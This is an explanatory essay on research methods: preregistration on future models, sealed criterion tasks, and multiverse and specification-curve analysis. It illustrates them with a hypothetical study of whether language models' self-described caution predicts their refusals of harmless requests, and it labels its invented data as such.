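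Random guessing is a poor explanation for the peer-review results, because an accurate model would label none of the reviews as AI-written. Of the 197 usable combinations, 23 (12%) reached the 3% threshold. If successive models were unrelated, 88% of the hacked results would fail to carry over to the next model, but only 74% did. A configuration that misled one model was therefore about twice as likely as average to mislead the next. With only 23 cases this could be chance, but it isn't evidence that a new model gives extra protection.

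The preregistered run is also inconclusive. If each of the seven results had a 69% chance of disappearing, six or more would disappear about 31% of the time. The count also depends on which model is treated as the one "before" the registration. GPT 5.4 was not on the plan's list of pilot models, and Thomas and colleagues added it later for completeness. Starting instead from GPT 5.3 Chat, the model released before it, gives five hacked results, all of which disappeared. The choice made little difference here, but a plan should specify such details.

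The case for committing to one configuration is much stronger. On the diary task, 15 of the 18 models with usable results had at least one configuration that produced a false effect, as did 12 of 19 on the peer-review task. A researcher who could search all 11 configurations on a new model would therefore usually find a false effect, while one who had committed to a configuration that produced a false effect on the previous model would get one only about a quarter of the time, and less often with a stricter threshold. Thomas and colleagues similarly argue against waiting for a newer model instead of registering, since four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one such configuration.

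The benefit comes from giving up the search. Committing to an older model that the researcher had never queried would work too, but readers would have to take the researcher's word for it. If the model is a future one, readers can check that it was released after the preregistration date.

Testing on a new model offers less protection against a bias that many models share. On the diary task, false effects carried over in 10 of 15 cases for two configurations, one that included a few worked examples in the prompt and one that restricted the model to its most probable words. For the other nine configurations, they carried over in 2 of 29 cases. The caution study could have the same problem, because a scale without reverse-keyed items could produce the same misleading correlation in next year's models.

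A researcher could also defeat the protocol by registering many plans privately and publishing only the one that succeeds. Registries make this harder but not impossible. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the registration site AsPredicted flags plans that are too similar and links similar plans filed within days of one another. But van Miltenburg and colleagues note that a plan can stay private indefinitely on AsPredicted, while the Open Science Framework makes plans public within four years.

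### Cohorts of future models

Thomas and colleagues' tasks need only one new model, because each model produces a complete result. In the caution study, one new model gives one caution score and one refusal rate, a single point on the graph, so the researcher has to register a rule for a whole cohort of future models to test a correlation between models.

The 20 models in Thomas and colleagues' study came out over 293 days. At that pace, 25 new models would take about a year to come out, and they would come from only four developers, with about six models each. If models in the same family correlate at .5 to .7, as assumed earlier, these 25 would carry as much information as 7 to 11 independent models. The table compares this cohort with two others, using the registered one-sided test.

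| Cohort | Effective number of models | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 models from four developers | 7 to 11 | .68 to .52 | 29% to 46% |
| 10 models from ten developers | 10 | .55 | 42% |
| 25 models from 25 developers | 25 | .34 | 82% |

Ten models from ten developers are about as informative as 25 from four, and could take much less time to collect. All four developers released an eligible model within 55 days after Thomas and colleagues registered their plan. If other developers release models at a similar pace, a cohort of ten might be ready in a few months. Smaller developers may release models less often, so the plan should include a closing date.

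Researchers have already tested registered predictions on a cohort. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used standard benchmark scores to predict how well models would do on harder tasks. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to report the results after four months. By September 1, they had collected 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they report that the predictions were accurate. A cohort can therefore be practical, though general capability is easier to predict than refusals, and several models in such a cohort may be different sizes from the same family.

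The caution researcher could borrow this method by fitting a line to the 25 current models and publishing the refusal rate it predicts for any caution score. Each new release would then test the prediction, and the researcher could compare the errors with those from guessing the current average. This test is stricter than registering a correlation. If developers reduced refusals in all new models, the line would predict rates that were too high for every one of them, even if caution scores still ranked the models correctly. A buyer who only wants to compare models needs just the ranking, so the researcher has to choose between the two tests beforehand.

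Checking the correlation after every release would bring back the problem of repeated testing. The researcher could instead plan two tests, after 10 and 25 models, and use a 2.5% threshold for each, which keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 5%. Another option is to run the registered study on 25 current models and treat the next ten as a separate confirmation. If the first correlation was a fluke, it would have only a 5% chance of reaching significance in the new cohort. But a test on ten models would miss a true correlation of .50 more than half the time, so a null result would be weak evidence against the first finding.

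A within-model design fits Thomas and colleagues' protocol better, because a correlation can be computed from one new model. The researcher could register 50 system prompts that emphasize care to different degrees, then measure caution and refusals under each prompt in separate conversations. Lin explains that the prompt is the independent unit, so asking the same questions many times under three prompts would still give only three units. With 50 prompts, a one-sided test would require a correlation of about .24 to reach significance.

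That result would describe only one model, and Lin advises treating comparisons among fewer than five independent models as descriptive. A researcher could repeat the test on the next ten eligible releases, which would take about five months at the pace Thomas and colleagues recorded. If the true correlations were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least nine of ten independent models would show a positive correlation only about 1% of the time. Models from the same four developers aren't fully independent, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than the 1% figure suggests.

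The within-model design is faster, but it only tests whether changing a model's instructions shifts its self-description and its refusals together. That might be useful to a developer adjusting a system prompt, but a buyer choosing between two models still needs the between-model correlation, which requires the larger cohort.

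## What does a held-out criterion task protect against?

A researcher can register an honest plan, test it on models released later, and still measure only the behavior that the questionnaire was most likely to predict. Suppose the researcher developed the caution scale by trying statements on older models and keeping those whose answers correlated with refusals on OR-Bench. A registered test on new models would show whether the scale predicts refusals on OR-Bench. It would provide much less evidence about whether the scale predicts refusals of harmless requests in general, because the researcher fitted the scale to OR-Bench.

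A held-out criterion task avoids this problem because researchers don't use it until the final test. They can also hold out requests, questionnaire items or models. Each reveals a different kind of *overfitting*, which means matching accidental features of the data that don't recur in new data.

| What is new in the final test | Example | Overfitting it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Half of OR-Bench, set aside at the start | A match to individual requests |
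| Questionnaire items | Eight unused statements about caution | An instruction that works only with the statements used to choose it |
| Models | Ten models released later | A chance pattern in the original 25 models |
| Criterion task | Requests for dark fiction, scored by a different rule | A match to the topics, format or scoring of OR-Bench |

A test set in machine learning usually contains new examples from the same source as the training data, scored the same way. In the caution study, that would mean new requests from OR-Bench. A scale could pass such a test and still fail to predict any other kind of refusal.

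### Items chosen for their link with the outcome

In 1950, the psychologist Edward Cureton described the basic mistake of calculating a test's predictive power from the same data used to choose its items. He chose meaningless items because they correlated with students' grades, and the resulting test seemed to predict those grades. Cureton called this kind of predictive power "baloney" (Vul and Pashler, 2012, *Voodoo and circularity errors*).

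The effect is surprisingly large in a study of 25 models. Suppose the researcher starts with 100 statements, and each model's answers are repeatable but have nothing to do with its behavior. By chance, the correlations between single statements and refusal rates will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about .20. The 16 statements with the highest correlations will average about .31. When the researcher combines *k* such statements with an average correlation of *r̄*, their unrelated variation partly cancels out, and the correlation of the whole scale with refusals is approximately

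*k r̄* / √[*k*²*r̄*² + *k*(1 − *r̄*²)]

With *k* = 16 and *r̄* = .31, this is .79, so a worthless scale would appear to predict refusals far better than human personality scales predict behavior.

Testing the scale on new models exposes the mistake more reliably than testing it on new requests or a new task. If refusal rates on fresh OR-Bench requests correlate .95 with the old rates, the scale will still correlate about .75 with them in the same 25 models. On a different refusal task whose rates correlate .60 with OR-Bench's, the scale will correlate about .47, which is above the significance threshold of .40. This happens even though the researcher had never seen that task, because the same models have the same chance pattern in their answers. In 25 new, unrelated models, the expected correlation is zero.

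Testing a scale only on new models can miss overfitting to the original task. If the chosen statements happen to describe OR-Bench's ten sensitive topics, the scale may predict refusals on those topics in any group of models but not refusals of requests for dark fiction. The final test therefore needs both a new task and models that the researcher didn't use in development.

### Brain regions chosen for their correlations

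Brain researchers made Cureton's mistake on a larger scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called *voxels*. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 55 articles that correlated this activity with differences between people. One reported a correlation of .96 between proneness to anxiety and one brain region's response to angry speech.

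Such figures are implausible because unreliable scores limit a correlation, as they did for the caution scale. When both measures contain random error, the limit is

√(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above .8 and voxel measures rarely above .7. These reliabilities would limit the expected correlation between the two to √(.8 × .7), or about .75, and many published correlations exceeded that limit.

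Vul and colleagues asked the 55 research teams how they had calculated the correlations in their articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality or emotion measure, picked the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues applied this procedure to simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. It produced very high correlations because, with ten people, only voxels with a correlation of at least about .7 could pass the simulation's threshold of p < .01.

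They thought a good psychology journal would reject the same procedure if a researcher used it on a questionnaire, correlating each item with the behavior and reporting the average of the best ones.

The article drew strong objections. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step way to find regions with a reliable correlation. They added that studies of typical size rarely produce large correlations from noise alone, and that Vul and colleagues' own data implied an average bias of only about .12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and said it consisted of two points that brain researchers already knew.

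Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, agreed that a properly corrected search can show that some correlation exists. They objected mainly to its reported size. Even their critics accepted that the selected correlations were too high, but the two sides disagreed about how much. One estimate of the inflation, .12, is the average difference between correlations from studies that selected voxels by their correlations and studies that didn't. This estimate is weak because journals also prefer significant results from the second group, so those correlations are probably inflated too. Of the 78 correlations above .74, 66 came from studies that selected voxels by their correlations.

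The most direct evidence would come from reanalyzing the original data, but Vul and colleagues knew of only one such reanalysis. When Poldrack and Mumford used separate scanner runs to choose the voxels and to measure the correlation, it fell from about .81 to .56, which reduced the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. The bias was large in this case, but one reanalysis can't show how large it usually was.

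That reanalysis held out scanner runs from the same people, much as a researcher might hold out a second round of questions to the same 25 models. Vul and colleagues had recommended this method but conceded in their reply that researchers may also need to hold out people. Three years later, Vul and Pashler had the impression that the biased correlations had become quite rare in new brain research and that separate test data had become more common.

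### Scenarios revised until they worked

Researchers can also select which behavior they measure. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* extends Vul and colleagues' criticism to research in general, because researchers choose the stimuli, task settings and outcome measures that give large effects.

A recent language-model benchmark, *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can happen for good reasons. It was designed to compare models' self-reports with their decisions in short scenarios, each targeting one *facet*, or narrow part, of a Big Five trait. In one scenario, the person or model is buying a plain office cup for 99 points and says how many extra points, from 0 to 99, an artistic version would be worth. A second prompt asks for the reason. GPT-5.4 then scores the number and the reason together from 1 to 5 for aesthetic sensitivity.

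The researchers first gave people the scenarios and a standard personality questionnaire. When scores on a scenario did not correlate significantly with self-reports of the same facet, they discussed what was wrong, rewrote the scenario and tried it again. After three rounds they had 11 scenarios. The final versions of nine had been completed by 94 people, and those of the other two by 47.

If a model describes itself as curious but doesn't act curious in a task, the model may be inconsistent, or the task may give curiosity little chance to show. Yang and colleagues make the second explanation less likely by using scenarios in which people's choices do match their self-reports. They criticize earlier benchmarks for skipping this check.

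But the check also sets a minimum for the reported correlations. To be significant, a correlation must reach about .20 with 94 people and about .29 with 47. The lowest retained correlations were just above these minimums, at .209 for trust (94 people) and .300 for emotional volatility (47 people). If the true correlation for some scenario were .05, the scenario could be retained only if the sample happened to produce a much higher one.

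A scenario with a true correlation of .20 would pass about half the time with 94 people, and its observed correlation would average about .28 when it passed. With 47 people, it would pass about a quarter of the time, and the average would be about .37.

Selection can't explain all the results. A scenario with no true correlation would have about a 7% chance of passing in the right direction if it were tried three times, with new people each time. If none of the scenarios for the questionnaire's 15 facets had a true correlation, about one would pass, but 11 did. The doubt is mainly about the weaker correlations, because the strongest, .543 for productiveness and .526 for sociability, are far above the minimum needed to pass and selection has probably inflated them very little.

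Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations "may partly reflect the adaptive item-selection process" and recommend testing the finished scenarios on new people. They paid participants about 20 yuan each, so testing another 94 people would cost less than 2,000 yuan. To be informative, the new test would have to report all 11 correlations, including any that were no longer significant.

### A flattering human baseline

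Yang and colleagues kept the scenarios in which people's behavior matched their self-reports, and they used the same people as the standard for judging models. This matters for the benchmark's main comparison because the selection was likely to make the people look consistent. The gap between self-report and behavior is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over the five traits. The human gap was 0.445, and 11 of the 14 models had a larger one.

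A simple formula shows the size of the problem. If self-reports and behavior have the same average and the same variance σ², the expected squared gap is

2σ²(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between them, which in people ranged from .38 to .56 for the five broad traits. If .47 is typical, the human gap of 0.445 implies a variance of about 0.42. If the correlation were .37 in new people, the human gap would rise to about 0.53, and two of the 11 models, DeepSeek V3 (0.471) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.505), would have smaller gaps than people. A drop of .10 is probably pessimistic, since selection hardly affects the strongest scenarios. Even with that drop, models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.834) would remain far less consistent than people.

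The models' own gaps don't have this bias, because Yang and colleagues chose the scenarios using only human data. Comparisons between models are therefore safer than comparisons with people. But they still depend on the assumption that scenarios revealing a trait in people reveal the same trait in models, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation.

A small gap between self-reports and behavior scores doesn't always mean that a model is consistent. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had the lowest gap (0.189) because both stayed near the middle of the scale.

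### Sealing the test in the caution study

The registered plan described earlier uses OR-Bench and XSTest, which are both public. Even if nobody on the team has run them on the 25 models, anyone can read which models refuse a lot. A stricter design keeps the final tasks away from the researcher:

1. The researcher defines the behavior that the claim covers and lists tasks that would count. For refusing harmless requests, the list might include medical questions, computer security homework, dark fiction, questions about historical atrocities and requests to delete old files.
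2. The researcher develops the scale on OR-Bench, using older models that won't be in the final sample.
3. A colleague at another institution draws four of the listed tasks at random, writes new requests for each and fixes the scoring rules. The researcher doesn't see any of this.
4. The researcher registers the analysis and deposits the final caution scores for all 25 models.
5. The colleague runs each task once, without looking at the caution scores. They then publish all four correlations and the average.

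This order prevents the researcher from adjusting the questionnaire to fit the refusals and the colleague from adjusting the scoring to fit the questionnaire. The tasks should also run in new conversations. When Yang and colleagues put the questionnaire and the scenarios in the same conversation, the average gap across seven models fell from 0.890 to 0.419, probably in part because of priming.

Drawing several tasks at random also allows a broader conclusion. Yarkoni argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that many of psychology's problems, including the replication crisis, come from failing to treat generalizability as a statistical question. For a claim about refusals in general, that means treating the tasks as a sample from a wider class, just as a significance test treats the models as a sample.

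Suppose the true correlation between caution and refusals averages .20 across the tasks on the list, with a standard deviation of .25. About one task in five would then have a true correlation below zero, and about one in six would have one above .45. The table gives the typical error in estimating the average, assuming that chance errors on different tasks correlate at .5 because the tasks use the same models.

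| Number of sealed tasks | 25 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .27 |
| 4 | .21 | .15 |
| 9 | .18 | .11 |

Using four tasks instead of one reduces the error more than using 100 models instead of 25. With a single task, the error would still be .25 even with unlimited models. The advantage of adding tasks depends on how much the correlation varies between tasks, which nobody has measured for refusals. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, however, the strongest correlations for four tasks ranged from −.59 to .67.

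The conclusion applies only to tasks like those on the list. If the researcher left out requests to an agent with access to files, the conclusion doesn't cover them, even if the colleague chose at random from the list.

### How a sealed task wears out

A task is fully held out only the first time it is used. If the researcher sees a weak result, revises the scale and tries again, the task has become part of developing the scale. A researcher who tested five unrelated scales with no real link to refusals would have up to a 23% chance of at least one success at the 5% level. Detailed feedback is worse, because if the colleague reported a separate correlation for each of the 100 meaningless statements, the researcher could pick the best 16 and get a correlation of .79 on the sealed task.

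Other teams can cause the same problem without doing anything wrong. Once the colleague publishes the results, anyone who designs a new caution scale can learn which statements worked, so the task is no longer held out for them.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Researchers query the sealed data through software that limits what each answer reveals, partly by adding random noise. This lets them reuse a large data set many times. The method is less promising for the caution study, where a correlation across 25 models already has a standard error of about .21, which leaves little room for more noise. Writing new requests is probably easier.

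Developers may train a language model on the test itself, a kind of leakage that psychologists don't face. Yang and colleagues warn that this could happen with their published scenarios, and suggest replacing them with new ones that target the same traits. Suppose a developer trains a model on the OR-Bench requests, so that it refuses 1% of those but 6% of similar new ones. Its OR-Bench score no longer indicates how often it will refuse users' requests. If developers whose models describe themselves as cautious do this more often than others, the correlation between self-described caution and OR-Bench refusals could turn negative for that reason alone.

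Keeping the requests private prevents leakage only until the test, since running them on a commercial model sends them to its developer. The colleague could check for leakage by comparing how often each model refuses public requests with how often it refuses new ones of the same kind. A large difference for only a few models would be suspicious, though the new requests might just be easier for those models.

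A held-out task can still be a poor measure. If every model refuses between 0% and 1% of the sealed requests, the correlation will be mostly noise, and the researcher will find out only after using the task. The $10 lotteries in Fish and colleagues' study had the same weakness. The colleague can reduce this risk by trying the requests on older models outside the sample and replacing any task on which those models barely differ. Replacing a task this way doesn't favor either result, provided the colleague decides without seeing any caution scores.

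Even clear success on several sealed tasks and new models would not show why a scale predicts behavior. Barrett (2009), in *Understanding the mind*, considers a test made of items that schizophrenic patients answer differently from other people. The test could identify patients well even if the items didn't measure schizophrenia. Similarly, a caution scale could predict refusals without measuring caution, for example if its scores and the refusals both depended on model size.

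## What does running every defensible analysis show?

A preregistered test gives one result from one set of choices. If the caution researcher registers OR-Bench and a 16-item scale, readers don't learn what XSTest or a shorter scale would have shown. In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher runs the test with every defensible set of choices and reports all the results.

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, introduced the method by applying it to a published study of 275 women. The original team had reported that single women were less religious at peak fertility, while women in relationships were more religious (p = .012). The team had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, how to predict the next period, whether a woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" was single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain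 dates.

Where they could, Steegen and colleagues took alternatives from the original team's other papers, so that team could hardly call them unreasonable. Removing inconsistent combinations left 120 versions of the data. Seven gave a significant result, and about six would be expected by chance alone. A reader who knows all 120 results has much less reason to believe the finding than one who knows only the published p-value, though these results aren't evidence that the original team tried many analyses.

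### Reading a specification curve

The table shows the caution study's 120 specifications, with invented results. The number after each option is the average correlation between caution and refusals across the specifications that use that option.

| Choice | Options and average correlations | Share of the variation in results |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire prompt | A .16, B .19, C .22, D .25, E .28 | 8% |
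| Scoring key | All 16 items .08, only items about refusing .36 | 86% |
| Measure of over-refusal | OR-Bench with indirect refusals .26, without .24; XSTest with indirect refusals .20, without .18 | 4% |
| Models | All 25 .22, without the two smallest .24, without two whose provider filters requests .20 | 1% |

The registered plan already includes five instructions and both collections of requests, so its 12,000 questionnaire answers and 29,400 responses are enough to compute all 120 correlations in the grid.

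A *specification curve* plots the results from lowest to highest, and marks underneath show which options produced each one. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed this display for all specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. In the invented data, the curve runs from −.04 to .48, with a median of .22. Of the 120 correlations, 114 (95%) are positive, as predicted, and 14 (12%) are significant.

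The scoring key explains most of the spread. The correlation is .20 or less in every specification that uses all 16 items, and .24 or more in every one that uses only the items about refusing. The median falls between these two groups, so no specification produces it. The full curve supports the conclusion that statements about refusing predict refusals in these models and the full scale hardly does. A reader who saw only the median would conclude instead that caution modestly predicts refusals.

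### Shuffling the data to test the whole curve

It is tempting to treat 114 positive correlations out of 120 as overwhelming evidence. But overlapping specifications tend to share the same chance result, as the earlier calculation for 120 tests showed. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore add a joint test, which compares the whole curve with the curves that would occur if no relationship existed. In the caution study, it could work like this:

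1. Keep each model's ten caution scores together (five prompts times two scoring keys). Keep its four refusal rates together too, along with its size and whether its provider filters requests.
2. Shuffle the sets of caution scores among the models. This breaks any link between caution and refusals but preserves the overlap among the scores and among the refusal rates.
3. Run all 120 specifications on the shuffled data and record a summary, such as the median correlation.
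4. Repeat this at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled curves whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

The next table gives approximate p-values for the invented curve, assuming that all the test statistics correlate at .8 when no relationship exists.

| Summary of the curve | Result | Chance of a result at least this extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation | .22 | 24% |
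| Correlations with the same sign | 114 of 120 | 42% |
| Significant correlations with the same sign | 14 of 120 | 11% |

Even 95% agreement on the sign is weak evidence here, because the specifications overlap so much. Simonsohn and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalyzed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but shuffling the names produced a result at least that one-sided about 16% of the time. Only 37 specifications were significant, and 425 of 500 shuffled data sets had at least that many (p = .85).

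They got a much clearer result for a field experiment in which employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names. Of 90 specifications, 85 were significant, and shuffled data almost never produced that many (p < .002). The experiment had also suggested that these applicants gained less from a better résumé. For that claim, the p-value was .03 using the median estimate, .13 using the share of specifications with the predicted sign and .16 using the share that were significant. Choosing among these summaries after seeing the results is therefore another researcher degree of freedom.

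Shuffling assumes that, if no relationship exists, any model could equally well have had any other model's caution scores. This is doubtful when several models come from one developer. Shuffling them individually removes the similarity within each family, so the shuffled curves vary too little and the p-value is too small. With six families of four models, the researcher could shuffle whole families instead. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which creates new samples by drawing from the original one with replacement. The researcher would need to draw whole families there too.

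### Two demonstrations with language models

Vaccaro's 2,430 anchoring specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from clearly negative to above 1.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The range also mixes arbitrary choices, such as which of two outlier rules to use in answering the same question, with real differences, such as those between models, which may be findings in themselves. A careful study would probably average over the five questions, which would narrow the range.

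In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins had models answer two questionnaires in place of 85 people, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Cummins tried 252 configurations, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and the grouping of the questions. The correlation between the two questionnaires was .26 in people, but ranged from −.40 to .78 in the simulated samples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from .24 to −.18.

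A sample of 85 people also gives an imprecise estimate. When Cummins split the people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by .24. The configurations were typically off by .26, so an average configuration did about as well as a small human sample. The wide range is a greater problem when a researcher chooses a configuration after seeing its result. The configuration that best matched one half of the people was off by only .003 in that half, but by .38 in the other.

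Cummins also reexamined a study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted people's survey answers from their other answers. The associations among the predicted answers had correlated .72 with those among people's real answers. Cummins tried 66 alternative configurations on 500 of the respondents, and the 53 that gave usable results produced correlations from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. The original correlation was therefore higher than most of the alternatives, but not the highest.

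Vaccaro measured a bias in numerical estimates, and Cummins compared simulated survey answers with real ones, so neither demonstration tests whether a trait score predicts behavior.

Research on people has come closer to that question. Beck and Jackson used a specification curve to vary the background variables in their study of ten long-running surveys, and concluded that personality still predicted later life outcomes. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes a 2017 multiverse analysis by Rohrer and others of birth order and narrow traits such as risk-taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference between older and younger siblings. The curves also showed which specifications a researcher could have picked to report a significant difference.

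### Which specifications belong together?

Kocielnik and colleagues published enough correlations for a very small multiverse analysis of the relationship between self-reports and behavior in language models. The table uses Fisher's transformation to average their correlations for the rating that best predicted each task.

| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Without implicit bias | .47 | .21 |
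| With implicit bias | .21 | −.04 |

Depending on which of the four cells they chose, a researcher could report anything from human-level prediction to none. The cells correspond to different questions, however. In a shared conversation, the questionnaire can prime the behavior, so only the right-hand column is relevant to a buyer who wants to know how a model treats ordinary users. Averaging all four cells would make the answer less accurate.

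Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that specifications belong in one multiverse only if there is no good reason to prefer one to another. They say options can fail this test because one measure is more valid or reliable than another, because two analyses estimate different effects, or because one analysis is more precise. They recommend an openly exploratory multiverse when researchers can't tell whether options are equivalent.

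A grid of five analysis choices with two options each has 32 specifications. If one option is better for each choice, only one specification in 32 (3%) uses all the better options, and the other 31 can obscure a real effect. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%.

Their argument would shrink the caution study's grid considerably.

| Choice | Are the options equivalent? | Treatment |
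|---|---|---|
| Five questionnaire prompts | No, because an average over all five is more reliable than any single prompt | Use the average |
| All items, or only those about refusing | No, because they measure different things | Run a separate multiverse for each |
| Models behind a provider's filter | No, because the filter's refusals aren't the model's | Leave these models out |
| The two smallest models | Probably, if the study is about models of all sizes | Run it with and without them |
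| Four measures of over-refusal | Unclear | Run all four as an exploratory multiverse |

This leaves two multiverses of eight specifications each. A reader could inspect every result in them, which is hardly possible with 120.

A researcher could reasonably disagree with several rows. Rohrer and colleagues expect such disagreements to be common, because social scientists often don't know enough to tell which analyses are equivalent. They describe a dispute between two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. Orben and Przybylski found only a small association. Twenge and colleagues chose different specifications and found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media.

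Del Giudice and Gangestad criticize Orben and Przybylski's curve for including more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about .80, but they estimate that the reliability of a single item from it would be only .14. At that reliability, a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .07.

A much larger multiverse led to a similar dispute. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas that used 3.6 billion specifications to argue that findings in political science aren't robust. Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified, and the results became more stable when most of those were removed. A larger multiverse may only contain more bad analyses, and its most common result isn't necessarily the most likely to be right.

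### Fixing the grid before seeing the results

Researchers can also shape the conclusion by choosing which specifications to include. In the invented data, a researcher could leave out the full 16-item scale on the reasonable grounds that only the items about refusing match the criterion. All 60 remaining correlations would be positive, with a median of .36. Under the earlier assumptions, the p-value for the median would fall from .24 to about .05. The researcher could publish every result in this smaller grid and still mislead readers if they left out the full scale because of its results.

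*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes having many researchers suggest the analysis options, so that one team can't add or omit them to suit itself. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend concentrating on the most important combinations and preregistering them. If nobody has already run the analyses, preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing a set of combinations for its results, though it doesn't establish which set is best.

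*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used this approach to reanalyze 324 finance and accounting papers. For each paper, AI agents rebuilt the data where necessary and tried to reproduce the main result. One agent then listed the possible analysis options. A different agent rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and combined the acceptable ones into a grid. It fixed the grid and the statistical test before any agent ran an alternative analysis, and no agent could read published critiques of the paper. The grids produced 62,409 estimates in total.

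For papers that reported a directional effect, an average of 68% of the specifications had the published sign, and only 25% also had a p-value below .10. These percentages don't mean that most of the findings are false. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main results, often because they could not recreate the original sample exactly. Among the papers they reproduced, an average of 41% of the specifications kept both the sign and significance. The grids also covered only the choices the rating agent considered most consequential, so they probably make the findings look more fragile than a random set of choices would.

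Gao and Xiao warn against expecting a credible result to hold in every specification. For example, if the true correlation in the caution study were .20 in every specification, only about 24% of the one-sided tests on 25 models would be significant on average. Most of the specification curve would be nonsignificant, even though the relationship was real and every analysis was sound.

### Adding a multiverse to a preregistered test

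Simonsohn and colleagues point out that an ordinary plan can blindly commit a researcher to one conclusion when an equally valid analysis would have given another. Suppose the registered test in the caution study gives a correlation of .45 on OR-Bench and XSTest combined. If each collection alone gives between .38 and .47, the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the researcher uses one collection or both. If OR-Bench gives .60 and XSTest gives .10, the scale may predict only some kinds of refusal, which the combined correlation would have hidden.

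A multiverse is less useful when the researcher has good reason to prefer the registered analysis. If the plan uses a balanced scale averaged over five prompts, and the researcher then adds unbalanced scales and single prompts, a clear result of .45 could then be reported as "significant in 14 of 120 specifications", even though most of the failures come from worse measures. A researcher whose registered test fails could also point to the 14 successes as evidence that the prediction was partly right.

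The researcher can avoid both problems by registering one primary test that decides whether the prediction succeeded and a small grid that shows what the result depends on. When no single analysis is clearly best, Vaccaro suggests registering the multiverse itself, with a rule for combining the results. The rule could be the median with its joint test, a pooled estimate or the worst result in the grid. Requiring the worst result to be significant is very strict, because one noisy specification would be enough to make a true prediction fail.
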